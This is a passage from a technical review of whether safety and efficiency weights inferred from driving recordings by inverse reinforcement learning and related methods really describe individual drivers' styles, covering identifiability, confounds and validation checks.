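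Treating the encounter as a game also seems sound. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model on 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. For vehicles with another one nearby, the model predicted positions with an average error of 7.62 metres, compared with 8.09 metres for a version in which drivers ignored each other's reactions. For vehicles with no others nearby, the difference was only 0.07 metres, as expected if the advantage came from modelling the interaction.

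The defined scale depends on the assumption that all drivers care equally about time and comfort. Suppose two drivers value safety equally but one is late for work. The model can't assign the late driver a higher weight on efficiency, so it can represent the hurry only as a lower wᵢ. At best, then, wᵢ measures concern for safety relative to everything else the driver wants.

### Comparing the weight with its own input

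Chen and colleagues support their reading with density plots for MA, in which weights are mostly low at high speeds and high at low speeds. Acceleration follows a similar pattern. But they calculated speed and acceleration from the same second of motion that the network uses to compute wᵢ. The plots therefore show how the network's output varies with part of its input. They would look the same if the network had learned a rule such as "give fast cars a low weight" and applied it to every driver.

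Training could produce such a rule for several reasons. Fast drivers at MA may really care less about safety. Or a car that is already crossing may have to pass close to others to reach its recorded end point, and a low weight makes such a close pass easier to reproduce.

Numerical convenience may also affect the weights. In the first version, Chen and colleagues explain that the summed costs produce very large gradients, the signals that adjust the network, so training keeps wᵢ small to limit them. If fast cars produce larger costs, this would lower their weights the most. In the revision, the researchers drop this explanation and call wᵢ a measure of sensitivity to safety.

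Comparing wᵢ with the speed over the next three seconds would help only a little, because a car's speed now largely determines its speed a moment later. A car moving at 2 metres per second needs four seconds to reach 10 metres per second, even at a brisk acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

### Global weights that barely moved

The four global weights all started at 1, and training hardly changed them:

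| Term | MA | GL |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Smoothness | 1.006 | 1.019 |
| Efficiency | 1.007 | 0.993 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues explain that they had already scaled the cost terms to similar sizes, so equal weights were close to the best trade-off and changing any one of them brought no benefit. This is possible, but scaling two costs to the same size doesn't make drivers care about them equally. It would be quite a coincidence if the best weights at an all-way stop and at a busy road with priority were both within 2% of the starting value.

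Another explanation is that training barely adjusted these weights. The learning rate was 0.0001. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step changes a weight by roughly that amount at most, so a weight would need about 100 steps in the same direction to move by 1%. The direction of change doesn't seem stable either, since the efficiency weight at MA ended at 0.991 in the first version and 1.007 in the revision. Starting the weights at 0.5 or 2 would settle the question. If they returned to 1, Chen and colleagues would be right, but if they stayed near their starting values, the table would reflect those values and not the drivers.

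The comparison between drivers could still be valid in that case, because every driver would have the same global weights. But the researchers would have chosen how much a unit of safety counts against a unit of delay, instead of estimating it from the recordings.

### Slow cars and stop signs

At an all-way stop, a slow car may be obeying the sign or waiting its turn. Zhan and colleagues describe MA as extremely busy, with drivers inching forward to compete for the next turn. The same person might approach at walking pace, stop, and cross quickly ten seconds later. If the network gives slow cars high weights and fast cars low ones, this driver's weight would suggest caution at the stop line and aggression in the middle of the junction.

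An impatient driver may even be stationary. Zhan and colleagues report that drivers on the side approaches at GL may wait minutes for a chance to enter, sometimes with a queue honking behind them. Meanwhile, a calm driver on the main road may pass at 40 km/h or more because everyone else has to give way.

In the two-car example, the encounter reveals little about either driver's safety weight. A prefers to go at any weight below 3 if B yields, and B prefers to yield at any weight above one third if A goes. Both drivers could have a weight of 1, and one would still cross while the other waited.

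The data may not determine the weight even when cars do interact. Khakpour and colleagues gave each vehicle its own weight for avoiding crossing traffic and tested whether the recordings supported it. They solved the game again with the weight set to each of nine values between 10 and 1,000, keeping everything else fixed. For 71% of the 55 vehicles tested, none of these values produced a clearly worse path than the fitted weight did. The penalty that this weight scales falls to about 1% of its maximum when vehicles are 9 metres apart, and the recorded vehicles were typically on course to pass 9 to 13 metres apart.

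Chen and colleagues' safety term has a threshold of 3 metres, and they count a collision whenever two planned positions come closer than that. Their model had no collisions in the tests. If the safety term is zero beyond the threshold, it was zero along every path the model planned in those tests, and small changes in wᵢ would not have altered those paths. The weight could still have influenced how the network learned to plan. INTERACTION contains more close encounters than most datasets, including near-collisions, so some of its scenes may determine the weight better than the Washington recordings did.

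A weight that researchers can't determine from ordinary recordings may still matter when two cars are close to colliding. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 encounters in which two cars would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. Raising every driver's conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. So a safety weight can describe something real about driving, but researchers need recordings of such encounters to learn it.

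### Checks that would decide the matter

The quickest check is to change one driver's wᵢ in a trained model, keep the recorded motion fixed, and see whether the planned path changes. In scenes where it doesn't, wᵢ shouldn't be read as a trait of the driver.

Researchers could also simulate drivers with known weights and test whether the method recovers those weights. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) describes such a test with three cars at an intersection. Costs inferred from 100 sample drives reproduced the true paths closely, but costs inferred from 20 led to noticeable errors. That paper used a different method and applied it to repeated drives in the same situation. Chen and colleagues' network has one second of motion from which to estimate each wᵢ, so it has to rely heavily on what it learned from other drivers.

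To separate the weight from speed, researchers could compare cars that approach MA at the same speed, make the same turn and have the same right of way. INTERACTION's detailed maps include the traffic rules, so the cars could be sorted this way. If wᵢ reflects something about the driver, the cars with lower weights should then accept smaller gaps. If the network has mostly re-expressed speed, the weights in such a group should be nearly equal, or their differences should not predict which gaps the cars accept.

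We can also use the data to test whether a driver keeps the same weight. Chen and colleagues' scenes at MA contain about 9,800 appearances by cars, but Zhan and colleagues counted only 2,982 vehicles there, so the average car must appear in at least three scenes. If wᵢ describes drivers, it should vary much less between one car's appearances than between different cars with similar speeds and manoeuvres. Passing this test would not be enough to show that wᵢ describes drivers, because all of a car's appearances might come from a single crossing. A stronger test needs recordings of the same people on different days, which drone footage of one junction can't provide.

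No one rated the drivers in the study, so the label "aggressive" is based on the researchers' expectation that aggressive drivers go fast and accelerate hard. Observers could watch the drone footage, with the stop signs and queues in view, and rate each driver without knowing the weight. Comparing cars at similar speeds would again be most informative, because raters may also mistake speed for aggression.

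## When different weights produce the same driving

The Washington recordings barely constrained most of the conflict weights that Khakpour and colleagues tested. Recordings of closer encounters might constrain them more. But some sets of weights produce exactly the same driving, so more recordings of that driving can't tell them apart.

### One headway, several explanations

Suppose, as before, that a driver following another car chooses a headway of h seconds by minimising

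C(h) = w_e h + w_r / h

The driver keeps a headway of h = √(w_r/w_e), where w_e is the weight on efficiency and w_r is the weight on risk (the delay and closeness weights of the earlier example).

A typical driver with weights (w_e, w_r) = (1, 4) on time and risk keeps a 2-second headway, while another driver keeps only 1 second. The second driver's weights could be (1, 1), which describe someone who cares about time as much as the typical driver but is careless about risk, or (4, 4), which describe someone who cares as much about risk but is in a hurry. The headway depends only on the ratio of the weights, so we can't tell from it which description is right.

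The ratio w_r/w_e is still well determined in this example. It is 1 for the second driver and 4 for the typical one, which is enough to say that the second driver accepts more risk to save time. But the ratio is no longer determined if two costs depend on headway in the same way. For example, the driver may dislike other cars cutting in, which happens more often when the gap is long. If this adds a cost of w_c h, the driver keeps a headway of √(w_r/(w_e + w_c)), and the recordings reveal only the sum of w_e and w_c:

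| Efficiency weight | Cut-in weight | Risk weight | Headway | Risk weight ÷ efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 second | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 second | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 second | 10 |

The last row describes a patient driver who guards the space ahead, and the first describes someone who only wants to save time.

Observing the same driver on a single-lane road could determine the ratios between the weights. Nobody can cut in there, so the headway depends only on w_r/w_e. If the driver keeps a headway of 1.2 seconds on that road and 1 second on the wider road, then w_r is 1.44 times w_e and w_c is 0.44 times w_e. This calculation relies on the third premise, that the driver has the same weights on both roads.

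### Scaling and shaping

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, leaves an optimal agent's behavior unchanged in every environment. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting money in dollars or cents. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because a researcher can reduce it by observing the agent in other environments, such as the single-lane road in the headway example.

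Some of this remaining ambiguity is hard to spot. Potential shaping, for example, adds a bonus to a reward function at one moment and takes it back later. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and a driver starts 30 metres behind another car. Each step adds a bonus equal to the gap before the step minus 0.9 times the gap after it. A driver who holds the gap at 30 metres receives 3 points per step, which total 30 after discounting. A driver who closes to 20 metres in the first step and stays there receives 12 points immediately and 2 per step afterwards, which also total 30. The bonus seems to reward closing in on other cars, but it adds 30 to every possible drive, so it doesn't change any decision.

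Rewards can also be shifted between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose taking a certain gap leads to a crash 1% of the time. A penalty of 100 for each crash then gives the same expected penalty as a penalty of 1 for each attempt, so a driver who dreads crashes will make the same choices as one who mildly dislikes that manoeuvre.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these are the only two ambiguities in two common models of noisy choice, provided that the researcher knows how noisy the driver is. One model is a version of the maximum-entropy model that allows for chance events. In the other, the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver is more likely to choose an action the better its long-run result. Recordings of a driver who always takes the best option contain less information, because they show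 which option was best but usually not how the driver would rank the others.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave several candidates, and they point out that this is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. An engineer who wants a planner to copy a driver on the same kind of road can use the reward function with or without the bonus, but a researcher who wants to describe the driver can't treat the two as interchangeable, because one of them seems to show that the driver enjoys tailgating.

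### Features that move together

These theorems allow any reward function, whereas a planner's weighted sum is much more restricted. A bonus for closing in can affect the learned weights only if the planner's features can express it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that having fewer features makes the reward easier to identify. Their result requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

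Driving features can easily break this condition. At a constant 30 metres per second, a headway of 1 second is a gap of 30 metres. A planner that penalises both a short headway and a short gap could shift weight from one to the other without changing any path. Recordings at different speeds would separate the two features, since a 1-second headway is a gap of only 10 metres at 10 metres per second.

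When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, their weights are identifiable in principle but hard to estimate. In the maximum-entropy model with two features, a correlation of r across the paths the driver might take multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is about 3 when r is 0.95 and 7 when r is 0.99. A small change in the data can then considerably raise one weight and lower the other while the predicted driving stays almost the same.

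A researcher can make the estimate more stable by dropping one of the two features or combining them, but the remaining weight then reflects both concerns. In the headway example, leaving out cut-ins would give a precise "efficiency" weight that partly reflects keeping other cars out of the gap.

### Two cost functions for one driver

Control engineers often use linear-quadratic models, in which the car's state changes linearly with the driver's inputs and the costs are squares or products of the variables. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) gives a two-variable example that we can interpret as car following. Let x be the actual gap minus the desired gap, and let v be the change in the gap over one step, so that x becomes x + v at the next step. The driver can change v by accelerating or braking, at a cost of u² for a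 change of u.

Two different cost functions produce exactly the same driving for this driver. One is x² + u², which gives no weight to relative speed. The other is x² + 0.5v² + xv + u², which has a weight of 0.5 on squared relative speed and seems to describe someone who dislikes closing in fast. The additional terms, 0.5v² + xv, equal half of (x + v)² − x², the change in squared error from one step to the next. When these changes are summed over a whole drive, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only the first and last.

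Suppose the driver starts 4 metres too far back. If the errors over four steps are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the squared errors add up to 21. A slower correction with errors of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives 26. The second cost function lowers both totals by 8, to 13 and 18, and leaves the cost of accelerating unchanged. The quicker correction's total is 5 lower under either cost function, so the driver has the same reason to prefer it.

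Zhang and Ringh prove exactly when such alternatives exist. In this example, they exist because the driver's input changes the relative speed immediately but the gap only one step later. A researcher could rule out the second cost function by excluding product terms such as xv, but no one could tell from the recordings whether the driver's own preferences include such terms. Zhang and Ringh also give a method that estimates the driver's response to each situation more accurately as the data grow, even where the cost function stays ambiguous.

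Their result concerns drives without a fixed end. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) instead covers tasks that end at a known time, which might include braking to a stop line. The best response to a given error changes as the end approaches, which gives additional information about the weights. Yu and Ni prove that a researcher can then recover the true weights, apart from their overall scale, even without knowing how the system responds to its inputs. The conditions are strict. The recordings must start from varied states, the responses must vary enough over time, and the final cost must be a known multiple of the running cost.

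Yu and Ni also define three numbers that measure how informative the recordings are. As any of them approaches zero, the possible error in the result grows rapidly. Publishing such numbers alongside driving weights would help readers see when a precise-looking weight comes from data that hardly determine it. However, the numbers rest on the assumption that the driver minimises a quadratic cost.

### Wrong assumptions about the driver

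A program that infers preferences from behaviour has to assume how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong that assumption can be before the learned reward function ranks ways of driving incorrectly. For the two models of noisy choice, the only harmless mistake is to assume the wrong noise level, which multiplies the whole reward function by a constant and leaves the ratios between weights unchanged. No mistake is harmless if the researcher assumes that the driver always takes the best option.

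None of these models is robust to wrong assumptions about how the car and traffic respond to the driver's actions, or about how steeply the driver discounts the future. A reward function learned under one set of dynamics may also lead to quite different driving under another, however small the difference between them. In the worst case, the learned reward function is as far from the true one as Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

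These results show that the inference fails for at least one reward function, so it can't be guaranteed to work. But that function may be an odd one that no planner could express with its few features, and small mistakes may often do little damage in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors. For driving, it is therefore more useful to ask which mistakes are likely and whether they would make a careful driver look careless.

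### Careful drivers who look careless

**Noise.** In the maximum-entropy model, larger weights predict steadier driving. For the driver with a 1-second headway, the predicted standard deviation of the headway is about 1.2 seconds with weights of (1, 1) and 0.4 seconds with weights of (4, 4). But the variation in the driver's headway could come from distraction, hills or errors in the position data, so it can't reliably show which pair is right. Only the ratio of the weights, which is 1 for both pairs, can be safely interpreted.

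Occasional lapses distort even the ratios between weights. Suppose a driver is distracted in one decision out of ten and then chooses between two options at random. For this driver, the cost of taking a dangerous gap is 8 higher than the cost of waiting, so the driver would almost never take it deliberately. Because of the lapses, the driver takes it 5% of the time, and a model that ignores lapses estimates a difference of only 2.9. In a minor decision about comfort, where the true difference is 0.41, the lapses lower the estimate only to 0.36. The estimates therefore understate the driver's concern about danger by almost two thirds, but the concern about comfort by only about a tenth. A researcher can include a lapse rate in the model, but estimating it takes many high-stakes decisions, and ordinary driving contains few of them.

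**A short planning horizon** can look like a low weight on closeness. A driver who looks only two seconds ahead may approach a queue fast because the danger lies beyond that. Suppose slowing down now adds 3 seconds of delay, keeping speed adds 1 unit of closeness in each of the next four seconds, and the driver's weights on delay and closeness are both 1. With a two-second horizon, the driver compares 3 for slowing down with 2 for keeping speed, and keeps going. A four-second horizon would raise the 2 to 4, and the driver would slow down. A researcher who assumes a four-second horizon will therefore conclude that this driver's closeness weight is below 0.75, although it is 1.

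In *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, Ozkan and Ma (2022) estimated the horizon along with the weights. They recorded one person following another car on 270 simulator drives, cut the training drives into 12-second segments, and fitted new weights to each segment for horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds. They kept the horizon whose features were closest to the recorded ones. The selected horizon varied between traffic scenarios, which they attribute to changes in the driver's mental resources.

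In the segment shown in detail, the fitted planner could come close to the recorded speed with any of the three horizons. If the weights can compensate for a wrong horizon, the recordings contain little evidence about either the weights or the horizon. Separate evidence of how far ahead a person looks, perhaps from eye tracking, would help more than another fit to the same speeds.

A driver who doesn't notice a cyclist behaves like one who doesn't care about cyclists. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case with a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. The driver gained 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice itself had no penalty, but the car slipped sideways on it 40% of the time and could then hit something.

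An IRL program received 100 of these drives, together with the true rewards. To explain why the driver crossed the ice, the program could add a bonus for driving on it, make the driver's choices more random, and change how the driver discounted the future. Even the best combination fitted poorly. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Someone reading the fitted rewards would also attribute the crossings to the driver's preferences, when the driver had not seen the ice.

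Banerjee and colleagues address this by inferring what the driver pays attention to. In simulations with 1,000 such drivers, they accurately recovered tendencies to overlook ice or cones. They were less accurate for parked cars, which were so dangerous that the simulated drivers usually attended to them whatever their general tendency. In a more realistic simulator with ten recorded traffic scenes, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver.

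This doesn't yet solve the problem for safety weights, because Banerjee and colleagues assumed they already knew the rewards. A researcher who knows neither the rewards nor what the driver saw would have to infer both from the same path. Banerjee and colleagues name this as future work, along with tests on human drivers.

Researchers often pool recordings from different drivers because they have too little data on each one. Suppose half the drivers keep a headway of 2 seconds and half keep 0.5 seconds. Their ratios of risk weight to efficiency weight are 4 and 0.25. The average headway of 1.25 seconds would give a ratio of about 1.6, which matches neither group and makes the careful drivers look much less careful than they are.

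Koev's (2026) Delft master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes other ways this can go wrong. With equal numbers of conflicting drives, the learned reward may arbitrarily fit one group or alternate between the two. If a few hostile drives are mixed in with many safe ones, the learned reward partly reflects the hostile driving, and the resulting car crashes more often than a safe driver would.

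Mixture models address this by learning several reward functions and assigning each drive to one of them. They need more computation, and each reward function is learned from only part of the data. Koev proposes a less demanding method, in which the designer chooses how considerate the car should be and training pushes the learned reward towards that choice. This may produce a better planner, but the resulting weights partly reflect the designer's choice, so they are worse evidence about the recorded drivers.

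The recordings may also leave out what a driver could have done instead. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a flexible reward function can absorb observation errors and unavailable alternatives. A driver boxed in by lorries may keep a short gap because there is no room to drop back. A model that assumes there was room will treat the short gap as a preference.

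### Units and the size of a weight

Even if the data determine every weight, the largest weight may not matter most. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set their planner's weights by hand and measured how much each term contributed to the cost. They caution that the weights' magnitudes are "not directly comparable", because the terms have different scales and add up in different ways. The weight on coming very close to other road users is 25 and the weight on progress is 1, but progress contributed the most to the cost in 94% of the planning cycles in which the car was moving.

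This is because the planner counts progress in metres over a three-second plan. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres, so progress contributes 30 to the score. The penalty for closeness is almost zero until the car is very near someone. A reader comparing the weights, 25 for closeness and 1 for progress, would think that closeness matters more, but would think the opposite after comparing the contributions. We can't tell from either comparison how the planner behaves when progress and closeness conflict.

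A common remedy is to normalise the features, such as by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, as Ozkan and Ma did, but the weights then depend on the dataset. Suppose two drivers both assign a penalty of 1 to each additional second of headway. One driver's headways range from 1 to 3 seconds and the other's from 1 to 1.5. If the researcher rescales each driver's data separately, the first driver gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5. Using the same scale for both drivers avoids this error.

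Sensitivity tests avoid the problem of units by changing a weight and counting how often the decision changes. Hu and colleagues varied six of their planner's weights one at a time, from half to one and a half times their normal values. The planner chose the same candidate path in 69% of cases when they halved the weight on progress, and in 79% when they halved the weight on staying close to the shape of the original path. For the other four weights, the figure was always above 90%.

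Such a test shows which weights affect decisions near their present values, but a changed decision may be trivial. Doubling the number of steps in Hu and colleagues' optimiser changed the chosen candidate in 52% of the cases they checked, but the first point the car would follow typically moved by only 14 millimetres. Measuring how far the path moves would better show whether anyone could notice the difference. With a human driver, researchers can run this test only on the fitted model, so it can show that a weight hardly matters in that model, but not that the driver has that weight.

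### More roads and more drivers

Data from the single-lane road in the headway example resolved an ambiguity that more data from the first road could not. Amin and Singh proved that observing an agent in different environments resolves such ambiguities in general, if the researcher can choose the environments freely and the agent acts optimally in each. Their example is asking a driver to cross different terrains. The researcher needs only a small number of environments.

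Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two particular environments are enough to identify the reward function. It checks the rank of a matrix built from how actions lead to outcomes in each environment and how steeply the agent in each one discounts the future. If the rank is high enough, the reward function is determined up to a constant. The test assumes that both agents have the same reward function and choose actions with a known amount of randomness.

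That last assumption limits its use for driving styles. Observing two drivers can help a researcher identify a reward function they share, but the researcher can't use the result to show how the drivers differ. Observing one driver in two environments avoids this problem, provided the driver's weights don't change between them.

Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of environments or agents can resolve the ambiguity when part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the environment. A driver may hate rain but can't prevent it by driving differently, so the dislike never affects how they drive. This ambiguity seems harmless for judging style, and a weighted sum can avoid it by leaving out terms that depend only on such conditions.

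### Averages and ranges

When several sets of weights fit equally well, a researcher could report their average. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a formula for such an average, the centroid, over a bounded set of the reward functions that fit. Lazzati and Metelli use the centroid to choose sensible behaviour in a new environment, where those reward functions would lead to different behaviour.

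The average is less suitable as a description of a person. With the cut-in cost included, all the weights between 0 and 1 that fit a 1-second headway average 1/3 for efficiency, 1/3 for cut-ins and 2/3 for risk. The efficiency and cut-in weights are equal only because the data don't determine how their total is divided, so the equality is not evidence of a balanced driver.

Reporting a range is more honest because it shows readers what the recordings don't determine. In this example, if the risk weight is 1, the efficiency weight could be anything from 0 to 1. Bayesian methods produce such ranges by starting with a prior, an estimate of how plausible each set of weights is before anyone looks at the data. Where the data don't constrain the weights, the range comes entirely from the prior, however many recordings the researcher adds.

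A prior that treats all rewards as equally likely can still favour some behaviours over others, as Lazzati and Metelli show for rewards between −1 and 1. The same happens in the headway example. If w_e and w_r are equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, the most likely headway is 1 second, and a headway above 2 seconds has a probability of 12.5%. If the researcher measured headway in units of 2 seconds instead, the same prior would make 2 seconds the most likely headway. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this problem by reshaping the set of rewards so that every possible behaviour is equally likely at the start.

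A range is also reliable only if the model of the driver is right. With enough data, fitting with the wrong planning horizon will produce a narrow range around the wrong weight. Researchers can guard against this by refitting the weights under several horizons and noise models and reporting how much the weights change.

### Which comparisons survive

Tran and colleagues write that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences", but the recordings can still support some statements about preferences. If driver A keeps 1 second and driver B keeps 2 seconds in the same traffic, then B's ratio of risk weight to the combined weight on the drawbacks of a long gap is four times A's. This holds however the researcher divides that combined weight between delay and cut-ins. It also holds if the researcher measures headway in tenths of a second, because both drivers' ratios then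 become 100 times larger.

The comparison supports a statement about a trade-off, such as "A accepts more risk for a shorter gap", only if the two drivers face similar traffic and the researcher uses the same features, units and fitting rules for both. It does not show whether A is careless, hurried or annoyed by cars that cut in.

Using the same model for everyone removes an error only if the error is the same for everyone. In the queue example, two drivers with a closeness weight of 1 behave differently because one looks two seconds ahead and the other looks four. If the program assumes a four-second horizon for both, it infers a weight below 0.75 for the first driver and above 0.75 for the second. If it assumes two seconds for both, the dividing line moves to 1.5, but the first driver still gets the lower weight. The false difference in concern for safety disappears only if the researcher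 models each driver with the right horizon. The same error could easily affect comparisons between experienced drivers and novices, who tend not to look far ahead.

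## Whether weights hold across situations and people recognise the style

Comparing two drivers' weights assumes that each driver has a single set. Engineers often find that one set can't reproduce human driving on every kind of road. The Volkswagen group first learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads. It later built a neural network that sets new weights about five times a second.

### New weights in every planning cycle

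In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) gave this network the features, steering angles and accelerations of every candidate path that the planner had just generated. The network uses these to infer what kind of situation the car is in and outputs 15 weights for the next planning cycle. The planner still scores each path with a weighted sum, so an engineer can read the weights at any moment. The planner averages the network's most recent outputs to prevent sudden jumps in the weights.

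The researchers recorded three drives through central Hamburg and divided the route into four situations: sharp turns, stops at traffic lights, stops combined with turns, and lane following. On the training drives, learning reduced the expected distance from the human path by 60% with one fixed set of weights and by 78% with the network. On separate test stretches, the network came 13% closer to the human path at traffic-light stops than weights learned specifically for those stops. In lane following, it did worse than constant weights.

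The network's weights varied most in complicated situations, but they also varied a good deal in lane following. Rosbach (2024), in *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, notes that constant weights worked best in lane following because they produce persistent behaviour. Changing the weights there made the planner's path less human, so some of the variation came from the network rather than the driver.

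The paper calls the weights for each situation a driving style. Sagberg and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite, a habit characteristic of a driver. If the weights change with the road, "the driver's weights" could be defined as their average over a trip, which would depend on the route. A city commuter and a motorway commuter would get different averages even if they drove identically on the same roads.

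The phrase could also mean the whole rule that turns a situation into weights. That rule may well be stable, but here it consists of more than 20 million network parameters, which nobody can read as a style. Comparing drivers only within the same kind of situation is more practical, as long as the situations really are alike.

### Whether the driver or the formula has changed

The fitted weights can change even if the driver's preferences stay the same. In the headway example, suppose a short gap is four times as dangerous on a wet road as on a dry one. A driver who gives delay and danger equal weight on both roads would keep a headway of 1 second in the dry and 2 seconds in the wet. If the planner has no feature for wet roads, the program will learn a ratio of risk weight to efficiency weight of 1 in the dry and 4 in the wet, which wrongly suggests that the driver cares more about risk on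 wet roads.

With a human driver, this is hard to tell apart from a real change in preferences. Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Planning on the fast lane*, used another planner as the demonstrator, so they knew how it worked. It drove around a simulated oval track among up to 15 slower cars. It had a hand-tuned reward function and a separate step that grouped the candidate paths and chose among them using extra features. The learned planners lacked that selection step.

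Their best network mixed the ten most recent sets of weights, so that the weights could change quickly when the driving task changed but otherwise stay steady. The paths it chose were 30% closer to the demonstrator's than those chosen with fixed learned weights, even though the demonstrator used a single hand-tuned reward function. The changing weights probably made up for the missing selection step. Human drivers also have habits that a planner's features don't capture, such as letting buses pull out, and changing weights could make up for those missing features too.

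### One set of weights for ten pairs of drivers

Another way to handle changing situations is to keep the weights constant and let the driver's targets change. Morales and Ferreri (2026) did this for powered wheelchairs in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*. They asked ten pairs of acquaintances to talk while driving side by side along an office corridor, sometimes around traffic cones, and recorded 409 minutes of driving.

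Their cost function penalises departures from preferred values, such as a speed that depends on the curve of the path and a separation that depends on how near the closest object is. "The weights never change, only the values they are measured against," they write. A driver who slows down for every bend can therefore have a constant speed weight. With one target speed for the whole corridor, the program would probably have needed a lower speed weight in the bends. So whether a driver's weights are stable depends partly on how the researcher writes the cost function.

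Morales and Ferreri fitted the weights by the maximum-entropy method and measured the result by its log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the driver actually did. Converting the scores back to probabilities makes them easier to compare:

| Weights | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all ten pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |
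| Fitted to nine pairs, tested on the tenth | −3.360 | 3.5% |
| All equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| None (chance) | −4.774 | 0.8% |

A probability of 3.5% is well above chance, because the model chose among more than a hundred candidate paths. But equal weights achieve about 69% of the improvement over chance, so the features, targets and scales the researchers chose explain more of the driving than the learned weights do.

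The second row matters most for driving style. Weights learned from nine pairs predicted the tenth pair almost as well as weights learned with that pair included. This is good evidence that the weights describe something the drivers had in common, but not that they describe individuals. It also suggests that there was little individual difference to find, at least in this task. The corridor was at most 2.6 metres wide, everyone had the same instructions, and the wheelchairs' speed limiter hid any wish to go faster than 1.24 metres per second.

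Morales and Ferreri don't report fitting separate weights to each pair, but their recordings would allow it because every pair drove in both directions, with and without cones. A researcher could fit a pair's weights in the clear corridor and check whether they predict that pair's driving among the cones better than the shared weights do. If the pair's own weights don't predict it better, the differences between pairs were probably noise or specific to the clear corridor.

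The weights in the finished planner also differ from those the program learned. The fit treated each instant separately, so it missed problems that build up over a run, such as the wheelchairs swapping sides or spinning in place. Morales and Ferreri changed several weights to correct these problems, and the planner's weights therefore partly reflect those corrections rather than the drivers' behaviour.

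### How much the same driver varies

The wheelchair drivers switched between two formations. In one they drove close together on a diagonal, typically 1.00 metre apart, and in the other they drove abreast, 1.59 metres apart. Every pair used both, spending 38% to 60% of the time in the close formation and usually switching after a few seconds. Position along the route explained less than a tenth of this variation, so the corridor wasn't forcing them to switch.

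Most of the variation was therefore within pairs. In the clear corridor, the sideways distance between the two wheelchairs had a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres, while a typical pair's distribution of distances was only 0.08 or 0.09 metres away from that of all the other pairs. The cost function is lowest at a single separation, so the planner held about 1.16 metres, which is between the two distances that people chose. Drivers mostly passed through that distance while moving from one formation to the other, so a researcher who read it as their preference would be mistaken.

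Zheng and colleagues tested 16 "drivers", mostly software planners, on the same recorded scenes, a comparison that would be almost impossible with people. The driver's identity explained 46% of the variation in sideways jerk, 28% in peak acceleration and 0.5% in average speed. The low figure for speed is expected, because the planned paths last only five seconds and start at the recorded car's speed.

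Most of the variation in the trained planners' acceleration came from something other than which planner was driving, even though planners have no moods or time pressure. A stable driver can therefore look quite different from one scene to the next, and a researcher needs many scenes to find the stable part. Applying a standard formula for the reliability of averages to Zheng and colleagues' figures suggests that about 10 scenes per driver would bring the reliability of average peak acceleration to 0.8, where 1 means no noise. Average speed would take about 800 scenes. These planners differ a lot in harshness, and human drivers who differ less would need more scenes.

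In some systems, the style itself varies from moment to moment. The planner of Qiu and colleagues uses a style code based on the car's own recent motion to adjust a map of costs around the car. The code could change within seconds if the car brakes for a pedestrian.

### Choosing the weights and watching the result

If weights determine style, then changing them should change the driving in a predictable way. The passenger system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues offers a direct test, because the researchers measured what the car did after each request. The language model gives each weight a whole number, which the program rescales before use. These are four of the requests, tried in the same simulated merge:

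| Request | Weight on keeping target speed | Weight against acceleration | Target speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be conservative" | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 5 | 7 | 10 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
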